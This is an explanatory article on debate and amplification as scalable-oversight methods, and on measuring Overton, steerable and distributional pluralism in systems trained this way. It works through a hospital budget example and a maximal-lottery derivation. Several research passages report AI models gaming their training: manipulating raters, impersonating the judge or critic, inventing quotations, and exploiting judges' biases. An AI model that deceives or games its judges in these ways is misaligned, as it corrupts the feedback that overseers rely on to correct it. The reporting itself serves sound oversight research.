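# Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism as criteria for AI systems trained by debate or amplification

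## How debate and amplification let people supervise stronger AI

Debate and amplification are methods of training AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. Both belong to scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Overlapping teams at OpenAI introduced the two methods in papers published in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for their answers before a judge, and the one that convinces the judge earns the reward. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts for AI assistants to answer, and a model learns to imitate the result.

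Descriptions of either method usually feature one human supervisor, but people disagree about values as well as facts. A system that serves many people may need to be pluralistic, either by setting out every reasonable view, by answering from whichever perspective a user specifies, or by giving answers in the proportions in which a population holds them. How far debate or amplification could produce such a system depends a good deal on where human judgement enters the training.

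### Tasks that people cannot rate

Machine learning needs a training signal, which is some measure of how well the system is doing. In Go, the rules supply one. For image labelling, a person can demonstrate the right output. People can also rate performance on some tasks that nobody can demonstrate. For example, a viewer who couldn't steer a robot through a backflip can still tell whether the robot landed it.

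In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei addressed tasks where rating also fails. They called setting economic policy and securing a large computer network "beyond human scale" because one person cannot take in enough of the situation to judge what the system did. Long-run results would eventually settle some of these cases, but for transit systems, another of their examples, each new data point takes ten years. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds machine code, which is too technical for most raters, and the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects appear too late to inform a rating.

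If people rate such outputs without being able to see the errors, they reward whatever looks right, and training teaches the system to produce it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and may track real benefit quite well until a system maximises it so hard that it manipulates users into giving high ratings. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system learns to exploit mistakes in the reward signal instead of doing the task.

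A second AI system could point out the errors, but its criticisms might also be wrong in ways the rater cannot see, and so might the criticisms of those criticisms.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned that regress into a game. In its simplest form it has five parts:

1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
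3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won, following an instruction such as to pick the one that said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent learns to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" uses the question of where to go on vacation as its running example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has no argument left that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice may not switch to Hawaii partway through, because that would concede that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

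The complete case for a destination is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single branch of it. If both agents are strong, each steers towards the branch where its opponent is weakest, so the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game can infer that the winner is probably the better player, even if the amateur can't evaluate the moves.

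Irving and colleagues make this precise by analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the human judge as a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. The judge alone can settle a question q by computing H(q). If a model proposes a solution x for the judge to check, the pair can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which is true when there is an x that the judge accepts. If an opponent then looks for a reply y that makes the judge reject x, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and the first agent wins only if the judge accepts x whatever the reply. Each further turn adds a quantifier. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems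 solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle questions far beyond its own ability. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge tests for primality. The judge only has to do some addition and that one test.

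Whether this carries over to people depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend whichever part of the falsehood the opponent challenges, and a single flaw is enough to refute it. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and at equilibrium both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The agents choose their own answers, so neither has to argue for a falsehood.

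Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, and their own evidence for it was a small experiment with MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. An image classifier served as the judge. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debating agents picked the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. These results required the agents to commit to an answer at the start. If the dishonest agent could change its answer during the game, the six-pixel result fell to 74.4%. The agents also could not misreport a pixel, which made it easier for the honest agent to win than it would be in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues also worried about belief bias, the tendency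 to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and they granted that a reader could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

The debate is used for training. Afterward, the system can stop after step 2 and give only its opening answer. For pluralism, this means the opening answer has to include any second reasonable view the user ought to see, because no opponent is there to raise it.

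### The amplification cycle

Amplification begins with a person, H, and an untrained model, X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team that H forms with several copies of X. To answer a question, H thinks of a helpful subquestion and asks a copy of X, repeats this a fixed number of times, and then writes a final answer. X then trains on the team's questions and answers until it can produce similar answers by itself.

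At first X answers at random and gives H no help, so X can only learn to answer questions that H can answer alone. H can then use X's answers to those questions to answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. Because the team of H and X includes X, it improves as X does and stays a little ahead of it. If everything goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would have said, though it need not reason by splitting questions. To save human time, a second model learns to predict how H splits questions and combines answers, and it stands in for H during most of the training.

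If the task is to compare two transit designs, the subquestions might cover each design's usefulness, total cost and risks. Usefulness can be broken down into which groups of riders each design serves well or badly, and cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. The division can be inefficient as long as it helps somewhat, because X can learn from a team that does even slightly better than X alone.

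In the 2018 experiments, a hard-coded algorithm replaced the person on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. X learned them almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real questions.

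The main difference between amplification and debate is who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of X with no stake in the outcome answers them, while in debate they are answered by an agent that has a position to defend.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes recursive reward modelling, in which people rate an agent's results with help from agents they trained earlier on simpler tasks. If the new agent writes a novel, for example, an earlier agent might summarise the plot. The ratings train a model of what the raters want, and that model supplies the new agent's reward. The paper describes the method as a form of amplification that uses rewards instead of imitation.

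### Debate as a training method in 2026

Most experiments on debate have used untrained debaters and tested only whether a debate helps the judge, and the results have been mixed. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), early short debates about a reading passage did not make judges more accurate, but later ones did when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge.

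Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the harder case in which the judge sees everything but is less capable. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model gave the verdict. Compared with the same setup without the critic, debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points on three of five model pairings. It made no difference on the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The researchers acknowledge that, with only five pairings, this pattern is more a hypothesis than an established rule.

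Training is a harsher test of debate because the debaters adapt to the judge's weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges still became more accurate on two-answer questions where a debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original proposal. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdict serves as the reward. The team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge accepted or rejected it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who read the solution and argued against it. The judge voted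 eight times; the solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest. In both versions, the researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

In the baseline, accuracy soon peaked and then declined while reward kept rising. The solver also began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. With debate, the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy held. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Two points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues concede that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They care more about accuracy holding up, which is reasonable because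 without an answer key nobody can tell when a model has passed its peak and training should stop.

The critic behaved less well. When it could write at any length, it produced long critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers had to impose limits of up to 150 words to keep the game balanced. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode the instruction and it learned to nitpick anyway. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the stronger judge's level.

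Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics under a weaker AI judge. In that experiment, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differed because Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems and had its reasoning restricted to make room for improvement. That may be right, but Kenton and colleagues' own critic behaved similarly until they limited its words. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* still lists judge exploitation as an open challenge.

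How much a dishonest critic matters depends on what the training is for. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they can mostly tolerate a critic that lies as long as the solver improves, because deployment uses only the solver's first response. They say the judge is a model because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and people cannot rate such attempts fast enough. People bring in human values by designing the rules of the debate, auditing the results and revising the protocol.

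Others doubt that making the models compete is worthwhile. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models work together to find the crux of their disagreement, and let them change sides. On expert-level questions, a weaker judge reached 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% after a standard debate. However, the models in the standard debate had to keep their initial answers, whereas Irving and colleagues let both agents argue for the same answer. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are broadly honest, and say that a dishonest model would threaten both methods.

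All these accuracy figures come from questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that the results may differ for value judgements, because a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery when there is no objective truth to check the verdict against.

### Whose judgement the training follows

Both 2018 papers represent the human with a single letter, H. In the complexity argument for debate, H is a fixed procedure that returns one verdict on each exchange. In amplification, H is the expert who splits questions and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues say they have no outside measure of a good answer and that the standard is implicit in how H combines the subanswers, "which usually involves both facts and value judgments". They count it as an advantage over human organisations that the copies of X, the model being trained, bring no conflicting preferences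 to manage. But the people who could have served as H may still disagree with one another.

Suppose two residents of a city disagree about which transit design is better because one expects 40,000 riders a day on the new line and the other expects 15,000. Ridership surveys or figures from comparable cities could in principle settle this factual disagreement. A good debate would bring out that evidence, and amplification would assign it to a subquestion. Now suppose the residents agree on every forecast, including that the first design saves most commuters five minutes but leaves one poor district without a bus. They may still disagree because one of them gives more weight to that district, and more evidence may not resolve this.

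Real disputes mix disagreements about facts and values. A resident who seems not to care about the district may only believe, wrongly, that another bus serves it. People can also revise their values after hearing an argument, or hold on to a factual error despite good evidence, so we need experiments to find out how far a debate narrows a given dispute.

The distinction matters when someone proposes adding judges. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges to remedy belief bias, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2026 result by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic judging errors could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that diverse juries may reduce. Both suggestions treat differences between judges as error, which is often fair for factual questions. If three judges are each independently right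 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time, and larger panels do better still. But if 70% of residents favour the first design because of what they value, the other 30% have made no mistake, and a larger panel is only more likely to choose the first design.

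## The three forms of pluralism and what each is tested on

Losing a vote over values doesn't make residents wrong, so a system that serves the whole city needs some way to represent their view. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. The paper discusses large language models, but its definitions apply to any AI system that takes a question and gives a response.

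### The definitions

Sorensen and colleagues write x for a question, y for a possible answer and M for the model. They start by sorting answers:

- A correct answer is one that someone can conclusively verify, or one with which "the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree".
- A reasonable answer is one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or one with which "significant swaths of the population would agree". Further restrictions may apply from the top down, for example on grounds of safety.
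- The Overton window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to x. In symbols, W(x) = {y ∈ Y | (x, y) ∈ R}, where Y is the set of possible answers and R is the set of question-and-answer pairs that count as reasonable.

They then define three kinds of model:

- A model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), so that its output contains every reasonable answer and no unreasonable one. A single response qualifies if it synthesises the whole set.
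- A model is steerably pluralistic, with respect to a list of attributes, if it can take any attribute a on the list and produce a response M(x, a) that faithfully reflects a. The attribute might be a culture, a school of thought or a particular value. A response reflects it faithfully if it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it.
- A model is distributionally pluralistic, with respect to a reference population G, if it is as likely to give each answer as G is.

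In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues use the name for a broader range, which can also include answers supported by evidence.

*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that restates the definitions, illustrates all three with the question of whether governments may moderate public social media. The Overton response covers free speech, the prevention of terrorism and the fight against misinformation. A steerable model bases its response on whichever of these the user specifies. A distributional model answers yes on grounds of public safety 45% of the time, no on grounds of free speech 32% of the time, and gives other answers the rest of the time.

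The definition counts an answer as reasonable if it has either suggestive evidence or substantial public support. This matters for oversight because an answer can have one without the other. If a small trial suggests that a blood-pressure pill slows a rare kidney disease, prescribing it is a reasonable answer even if hardly anyone outside the trial has heard of the result. Recommending a treatment that several good trials found useless is also reasonable under this definition if a large part of the public favours it, unless someone uses a top-down restriction to remove that answer. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn Overton window can lead to false balance, where a model presents a weak position as the equal of a strong one. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but add that current models struggle to do this.

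Debate should favour the evidence side of the definition. A debater wins by making points that the judge can check and accept, and those points can support an answer that nobody held beforehand. Researchers who measure Overton pluralism have tended to use public support instead. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, sorted survey participants into groups by their votes on one another's statements and treated each group as a viewpoint. A system that found the kidney pill through debate would get no credit for it on such a test.

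Evidence settles much less when a question turns on values, so there public support does most of the work of deciding what is reasonable.

Sorensen and colleagues mention scalable oversight only once, as a possible use of Overton pluralism. They suggest that a model that sets out several reasonable answers could help people annotate the outputs of other models, both when there is a single true answer and when the aim is a diversity of views. The dissertation keeps the remark unchanged. Sorensen and colleagues do not address whether debate or amplification would produce a pluralistic model.

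### One question, three scores

In an invented case that illustrates the differences, a hospital has money for only one of three things: a costly drug that would help a few patients (A), a screening programme for many people (B), or more nurses (C). In a poll of the town it serves, 40% of residents put the drug first, 35% the screening and 25% the nurses. All three options have enough support to count as reasonable.

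Consider a system that recommends the drug whenever nobody specifies a perspective. It covers one view of three, so its coverage is 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also use a weighted version, in which each view counts in proportion to the people who hold it, and on that measure the system scores 0.40. Its total variation distance from the town is

½ (|1 − 0.40| + |0 − 0.35| + |0 − 0.25|) = 0.60.

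The system would have to move 60% of its answers from the drug to the other two options to match the town.

None of these numbers measures steerability. If a user asks for the view of someone who puts prevention first, the system may recommend the screening and give reasons that person would accept. If it answers as well from every other permitted perspective, it is perfectly steerable, even though it gives the same answer to everyone who doesn't specify one.

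For comparison, a second system recommends one option each time, chosen at random with probabilities matching the town's proportions. A third sets out the case for all three options every time.

| What the system does when nobody specifies a perspective | Coverage of each response | Weighted coverage | Distance from the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends the drug | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Recommends one option at random, in the town's proportions | 0.33 | 0.345 on average | 0 |
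| Sets out all three options | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last distance is 1.00 because "all three have a case" counts as a fourth answer, which nobody in the poll gave. If the response were instead split into its three options, each with a third of the weight, the total variation distance would fall to 0.08. Either way, the system's distribution differs from the town's, which fits Sorensen and colleagues' remark that Overton pluralism may be at odds with distributional pluralism.

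The random system in the second row matches the town's distribution of views exactly, but its weighted coverage is lower than that of the system that always recommends the drug. The random system averages 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345 because it sometimes gives the less popular answers. If a response can contain only one view, a system maximises weighted coverage by giving the most popular view every time.

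The scores also depend on what counts as a "significant swath" of the population, because the definition doesn't set a percentage. If the hospital required 30% support, the nurses' view would fall outside the Overton window. Coverage for the drug-only system would then rise from a third to a half, even though the system hadn't changed.

Sorensen and colleagues do not claim that every system should have all three properties. A board member about to vote probably wants to see all three options, while someone writing the nurses' submission wants a model that can argue from the nurses' perspective. Matching the town's proportions helps a researcher simulate a poll, but is less useful to a patient who asks one question and gets one randomly chosen reply.

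### The answer, the arguments and the verdicts

Researchers test an ordinary chatbot on its responses, but debate and amplification also produce other things to test. A debate leaves a record of the arguments and, when several judges read it, a spread of verdicts. Amplification leaves a record of subquestions and subanswers, which different people in the role of H may combine into different conclusions. Sorensen and colleagues didn't need to distinguish these objects, because they weren't writing about either method. But someone who claims that a system trained by debate is pluralistic has to say which object the claim is about, because a system can pass on one and fail on another.

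In the hospital case, suppose one debater argues for funding the drug and the other for funding the screening. Partway through, the second debater points out that the price of the drug would also pay for enough nurses to prevent more deaths than the drug. A board member who reads the whole record sees all three views, so the record has a coverage of 1. If the hospital deploys only the first debater's opening answer, users see only "fund the drug", and coverage falls to a third.

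The reverse can also happen, with a broad answer and a debate record that covers almost none of it. A model might open with a fair account of all three options, only for its opponent to attack one figure in the drug's budget and the debaters to spend their remaining turns on that figure. Good debates may often narrow in this way, since each follows a single branch of the argument. Irving and Askell note in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that skilled debaters make that branch good evidence for the result. The branch may still leave out things that people care about.

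Suppose a hundred judges who are representative of the town say which option they favour after the debates, and they split 40, 35 and 25. The distance between their verdicts and the town is zero. But if the trained model still recommends the drug every time, its own distance from the town is 0.60. An experimenter who tested only the verdicts would call the system distributionally pluralistic, even though it would never tell a resident about the nurses.

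Verdicts also pose practical problems. They only form a distribution if several people judge the same debate, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that existing experiments use one judge per debate. It used panels of three to seven judges because groups often judge more accurately than individuals, but panels of that size are too small to estimate proportions. If seven judges are drawn at random from a town where 40% favour the drug, the standard error on that share is about 19 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the town from one that is evenly split. With a thousand judges, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

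A verdict may also fail to express what the judge wants. If judges are told to reward useful true statements, a resident who wants more nurses could honestly award the debate to the drug's advocate for being more accurate. A two-sided debate also gives the 25% who prefer nurses no way to say so. An experimenter interested in the judges' values should therefore ask them after each debate both who argued better and which option the hospital should fund.

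For steerable pluralism, the main contrast is between the system's answer and the reasons in the debate record. When a user asks for the view of someone who puts prevention first, recommending the screening looks faithful to that view. But the record's only argument for the screening may be that it will save the hospital money, which is not why such a person wants it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, separates matching people's answers from recovering their reasons, and requires separate evidence for the second. A debate record at least contains reasons that people with the perspective could check.

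Researchers can measure the deployed answer by reading off the probability that a model assigns to the first token of each option, by sampling many complete answers, or by asking the model to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani call these "distinct observables" and warn against treating them as interchangeable. For example, a model could report correctly that the town divides 40, 35 and 25 percent and still recommend the drug to everyone who asks what to fund. Results can also depend on the order of the options and on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

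For most purposes, the deployed answer should be the main thing tested, because users receive it and the 2024 definitions describe it. The record needs a separate test if anyone, such as a hospital board, will read it. Verdicts differ from both because they are mostly information about people. If the judges are representative and say what they would fund, their verdicts may be more useful as a standard for testing the answer than as something to test.

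### Whose judgements count

Distributional pluralism explicitly requires a reference population, but the other two forms need one too. Overton pluralism's "significant swaths of the population" is undefined until someone specifies the population, and under steerable pluralism, a claim to speak faithfully for nurses has to be checked against the views of actual nurses. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general-purpose model like ChatGPT, but leave the question open.

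Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three kinds of reference. An aggregate population is a defined set of people whom researchers treat as a whole, which can be as narrow as a sample from one country. A country or region is the reference when geography is part of the comparison. A subgroup is a part of the population defined by social or demographic attributes, such as age. The hospital could compare its system with the whole town, with several towns separately, or with each of the town's age groups.

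The aggregate is the simplest choice for the hospital. Everyone who pays for it and uses it counts equally, and the sample is as large as possible. But errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose the half of residents under 50 split 20, 50 and 30 percent between the drug, the screening and the nurses, and the older half split 60, 20 and 20 percent. The average is 40, 35 and 25 percent. A system that gave each group the other's proportions would match the town perfectly but be at a distance of 0.40 from each group. Wu and Bodhwani construct a similar case with two options, where the distance is zero overall and 0.60 within each group. They point out that this shows what is mathematically possible and isn't evidence that existing systems behave this way.

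A regional reference makes sense when the decision is regional. Towns differ in their residents' ages, illnesses and incomes, and a system tuned to the national average could serve most of them badly. But people within a country or region also disagree, and a model can reproduce the dominant norm while missing that disagreement. When countries are compared, differences in translation or survey method can also look like differences in values.

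Subgroup results reveal errors that averages hide, but they are less precise. If 1,000 residents answer the hospital's poll, the standard error on the drug's 40% is about 1.5 percentage points. For a subgroup of 25 respondents with the same split, it is about 10 points. Dividing the sample by age, gender and religion at once will produce many groups that small. Stereotyping is another risk. When two groups mostly agree, a model that exaggerates their differences may look sensitive to diversity that it has invented. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions that different groups answer alike to catch this.

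Researchers have used the three kinds of reference unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 papers by form of pluralism and kind of reference, which gave 38 pairings because some papers had more than one. Seventeen pairings used a country or region, 14 a subgroup and 7 an aggregate. All four Overton pairings used an aggregate, so none of the papers they classified tested whether a model covers the views that a particular group finds reasonable. They caution that these counts describe only the papers they selected and that they may have missed others.

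Some studies use a profession as the reference. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared the values in models' reasoning about clinical decisions with those of physicians. When it weighted values by the physicians' own choices, the models' coverage averaged 0.85, but a companion score for emphasis averaged only 0.62. The models' reasoning included most of what physicians prioritise but emphasised only a subset of it. Physicians seem a sensible reference for a clinical decision but a more debatable one for the hospital's budget, since they know more about the drug than other residents do, but those residents will also live with the choice. Wu and Bodhwani add that a role may reflect the responsibilities of a job more than a person's own preferences, so a doctor might answer differently as a doctor and as a taxpayer.

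Developers have good reasons to be selective about judges, which adds a further complication. Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who predicted world events better than many professionals. They would also remove people who still give poor data after training, as long as the filter doesn't introduce too much bias. Such selection is reasonable for factual questions, but on questions of values it can unintentionally change the reference population.

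Suppose the hospital selects its judges with a reasoning test. Half of the residents who favour the drug pass, perhaps because they are older and less used to such tests, along with 80% of everyone else. The resulting panel splits roughly 29%, 41% and 29%, which puts the screening programme ahead although nobody has changed their mind. Reweighting the panel to match the town's ages might correct some of this distortion, provided that residents who pass have the same values as residents of the same age who fail. The hospital could check this assumption by asking both groups which option they prefer.

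Irving and Askell wrote mainly about aligning AI to an individual, arguing that the problem is already hard for one person. They said the group case was still important, but they did not try to settle whose values should count.

### Before or after the arguments

The hospital's figures of 40, 35 and 25 reflect what residents thought before they heard the arguments. The alternative is to use their conclusions afterward, which may be quite different.

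Existing opinion has the advantage that people actually hold it. Researchers can measure it cheaply in large representative samples, without having to decide which arguments respondents should hear. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compares language models with the US population and groups within it, using public opinion surveys to measure people's views. A moral argument for using existing opinion is that residents may reasonably want a system to represent the views they have, and resent one that represents the views someone thinks they would have if better informed.

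Existing opinion depends partly on how the pollster asks. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists*, a post that accompanied Irving and Askell's essay, notes that people's judgements of how wrong an action is can vary with whether the word "morally" appears in the question. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a harsher criticism from sociologists, who call public opinion an artefact because polls mix informed and uninformed answers and because someone chooses how to frame the questions.

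A more basic objection for scalable oversight is that if most residents have never seen the drug's survival figures, matching their poll answers reproduces the unaided judgement that debate was supposed to improve.

Irving and Askell argue that asking people directly which of two options they prefer may be less accurate than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. The hospital's question would change from "the drug or the screening?" to something like "the drug or the screening, given that the drug adds six weeks of life on average?" They expect direct questions to draw mostly on fast, intuitive thinking, and would like answers that combine it with slower deliberation. Their ideal is reflective equilibrium, which they describe as the answer a person would give after learning to avoid their own biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Debate is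 meant to approximate that answer with a real judge and a limited number of turns.

The choice of reference can reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose that after a careful debate the residents divide 20, 50 and 30, because many had expected the drug to do more. One system gives its answers in those proportions, and another keeps to the original poll. The first system is at a distance of 0.20 from existing opinion and zero from informed judgement, and the second is the reverse. If the testers used the old poll, they would therefore mark down a system trained on the results of a debate that residents had learned from.

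The Overton window can shift in the same way. During the debate, someone might propose negotiating a lower price for the drug and spending the savings on nurses, and a good share of residents might come to prefer this. A system that then presents four options, including the new one, has full coverage against both the old poll and the residents' new judgement. But its validity, the share of its options that people support, is 0.75 against the old poll and 1 against the new judgement.

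The right result in a test of steerable pluralism can depend on whether the attribute is a value or a group. If the evidence shows that the screening prevents hardly any illness, putting prevention first may mean funding something else. But most people who put prevention first may still favour the screening because they haven't seen the evidence. A system steered to the value should drop the screening, while one steered to those people as they are should keep it. Either could count as faithful under Sorensen and colleagues' definitions, so the tester has to say which attribute was intended.

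Irving and Askell raise several problems with informed judgement. They doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mixture of reasoning, emotion and intuition. They also describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is strong enough to follow the arguments may shed biases, but a weak judge may end up more biased because the debaters learn to exploit the bias. They do not know which kind of judge most people are. So even though residents changed their minds after a debate, they may not have become better informed.

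Another objection is that informed judgement is hypothetical. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* makes this point about deliberative polls, the best-established method of measuring informed judgement. Most of the town will never sit through a debate, so the 20, 50 and 30 would describe a public that doesn't exist. Participants also have to choose between options the organisers fixed in advance, which would exclude the cheaper drug deal unless somebody had already thought of it.

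Still, deliberative polling is one way to obtain an informed reference without relying on the AI system under test. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses such polls as a standard for how AI should influence people's views, and describes the procedure. Organisers poll a random, representative sample of citizens, give them balanced and carefully vetted materials, bring them together in small groups where they can question competing experts, and then poll them again.

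If the hospital's AI debaters supplied the arguments that shaped the reference panel, and the hospital then tested a model trained by the same debaters against that panel, a close match could mean only that the debaters had persuaded both. A panel that learned about the options from human experts would be a fairer test. Polling before and after is also useful, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* warns that without a measure of prior beliefs, nobody can separate the effect of a debate from what the judges already thought.

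Which reference to use depends on what the system claims to do. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish describing what people believe from deciding how to act on it. If the hospital wants to know how the town would vote tomorrow, existing opinion is the right reference, and an informed panel would give the wrong answer. If it wants advice on a question that residents can't judge unaided, informed judgement is the better reference, and the original poll is a useful baseline for measuring how far the arguments moved people and in which direction.

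The residents may still disagree when they are better informed. Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to disagree about which actions are good even at reflective equilibrium. The informed reference may well remain a division like 20, 50 and 30. If so, whoever trains the debaters still has to convert the panel's divided judgments into a reward.

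## What debate training rewards when judges hold different values

The simplest way to get a reward from divided judges is to draw one at random for each debate and let that person decide who wins. Over many debates, each part of the population supplies verdicts in proportion to its size, but the trained system's answers generally won't match the proportions in which people hold each view. Depending on people's second choices, the system may learn to mix its answers in quite different proportions, or to give the same answer every time.

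The derivation that follows is original, although it relies on standard results about games and voting.

### A debate before a random judge

Suppose the debaters are answering the hospital's question, and each opens by recommending the drug, the screening or more nurses. Neither debater knows who the judge will be, and neither sees the other's recommendation before making its own. The derivation needs three further assumptions:

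1. Both debaters play optimally. Each makes the best case for its recommendation, and neither could win more often by choosing its recommendations differently.
2. Arguments settle facts but leave values fixed. By the end of the debate, every judge has the same accurate picture of all three options, so any disagreement that remains comes from values.
3. Verdicts are sincere. The judge gives the win to the debater whose recommendation they would rather the hospital followed, and tosses a coin if the two recommendations are the same.

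We can then leave the arguments out of the calculation. A debater who recommends y against an opponent who recommends z wins if the judge prefers y to z. Since the judge is chosen at random, the probability of this is P(y, z), the share of the population that prefers y to z. If both debaters recommend y, a coin toss decides the winner, so P(y, y) = ½.

The game is zero-sum and has the same rules for both debaters, so neither can expect to win more than half the time against an optimal opponent. If p(y) is the probability that a debater recommends y, an optimal p has to win at least half the time against anything the opponent might recommend:

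Σ p(y) P(y, z) ≥ ½ for every z, where the sum runs over all answers y.

This is the definition of a maximal lottery, a random choice among answers with probabilities set so that no other answer or random choice beats it on average in pairwise votes. Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s and Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. Other researchers have since rediscovered it under several names, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

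If one answer is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others, both debaters should always give it, because any other answer would lose to it more often than not. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no exact ties, always giving one answer is optimal only in this case.

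The proof is for Nash learning from human feedback, a training method from Google DeepMind in which two language models each try to produce the response that people will prefer. This is effectively a debate that stops after the opening answers. If arguments settle questions of fact but don't change judges' values, as assumed here, the result also applies to debate, with judges' informed preferences replacing their first impressions.

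### A town with a cycle

Suppose that once the residents know the facts, their first choices still divide 40, 35 and 25, and their full rankings are as follows:

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Drug | Screening | Nurses |
| 35% | Screening | Nurses | Drug |
| 25% | Nurses | Drug | Screening |

The drug beats the screening by 65 to 35, the screening beats the nurses by 75 to 25, and the nurses beat the drug by 60 to 40. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. If a debater always recommended the drug, its opponent could recommend the nurses and win 60% of the time.

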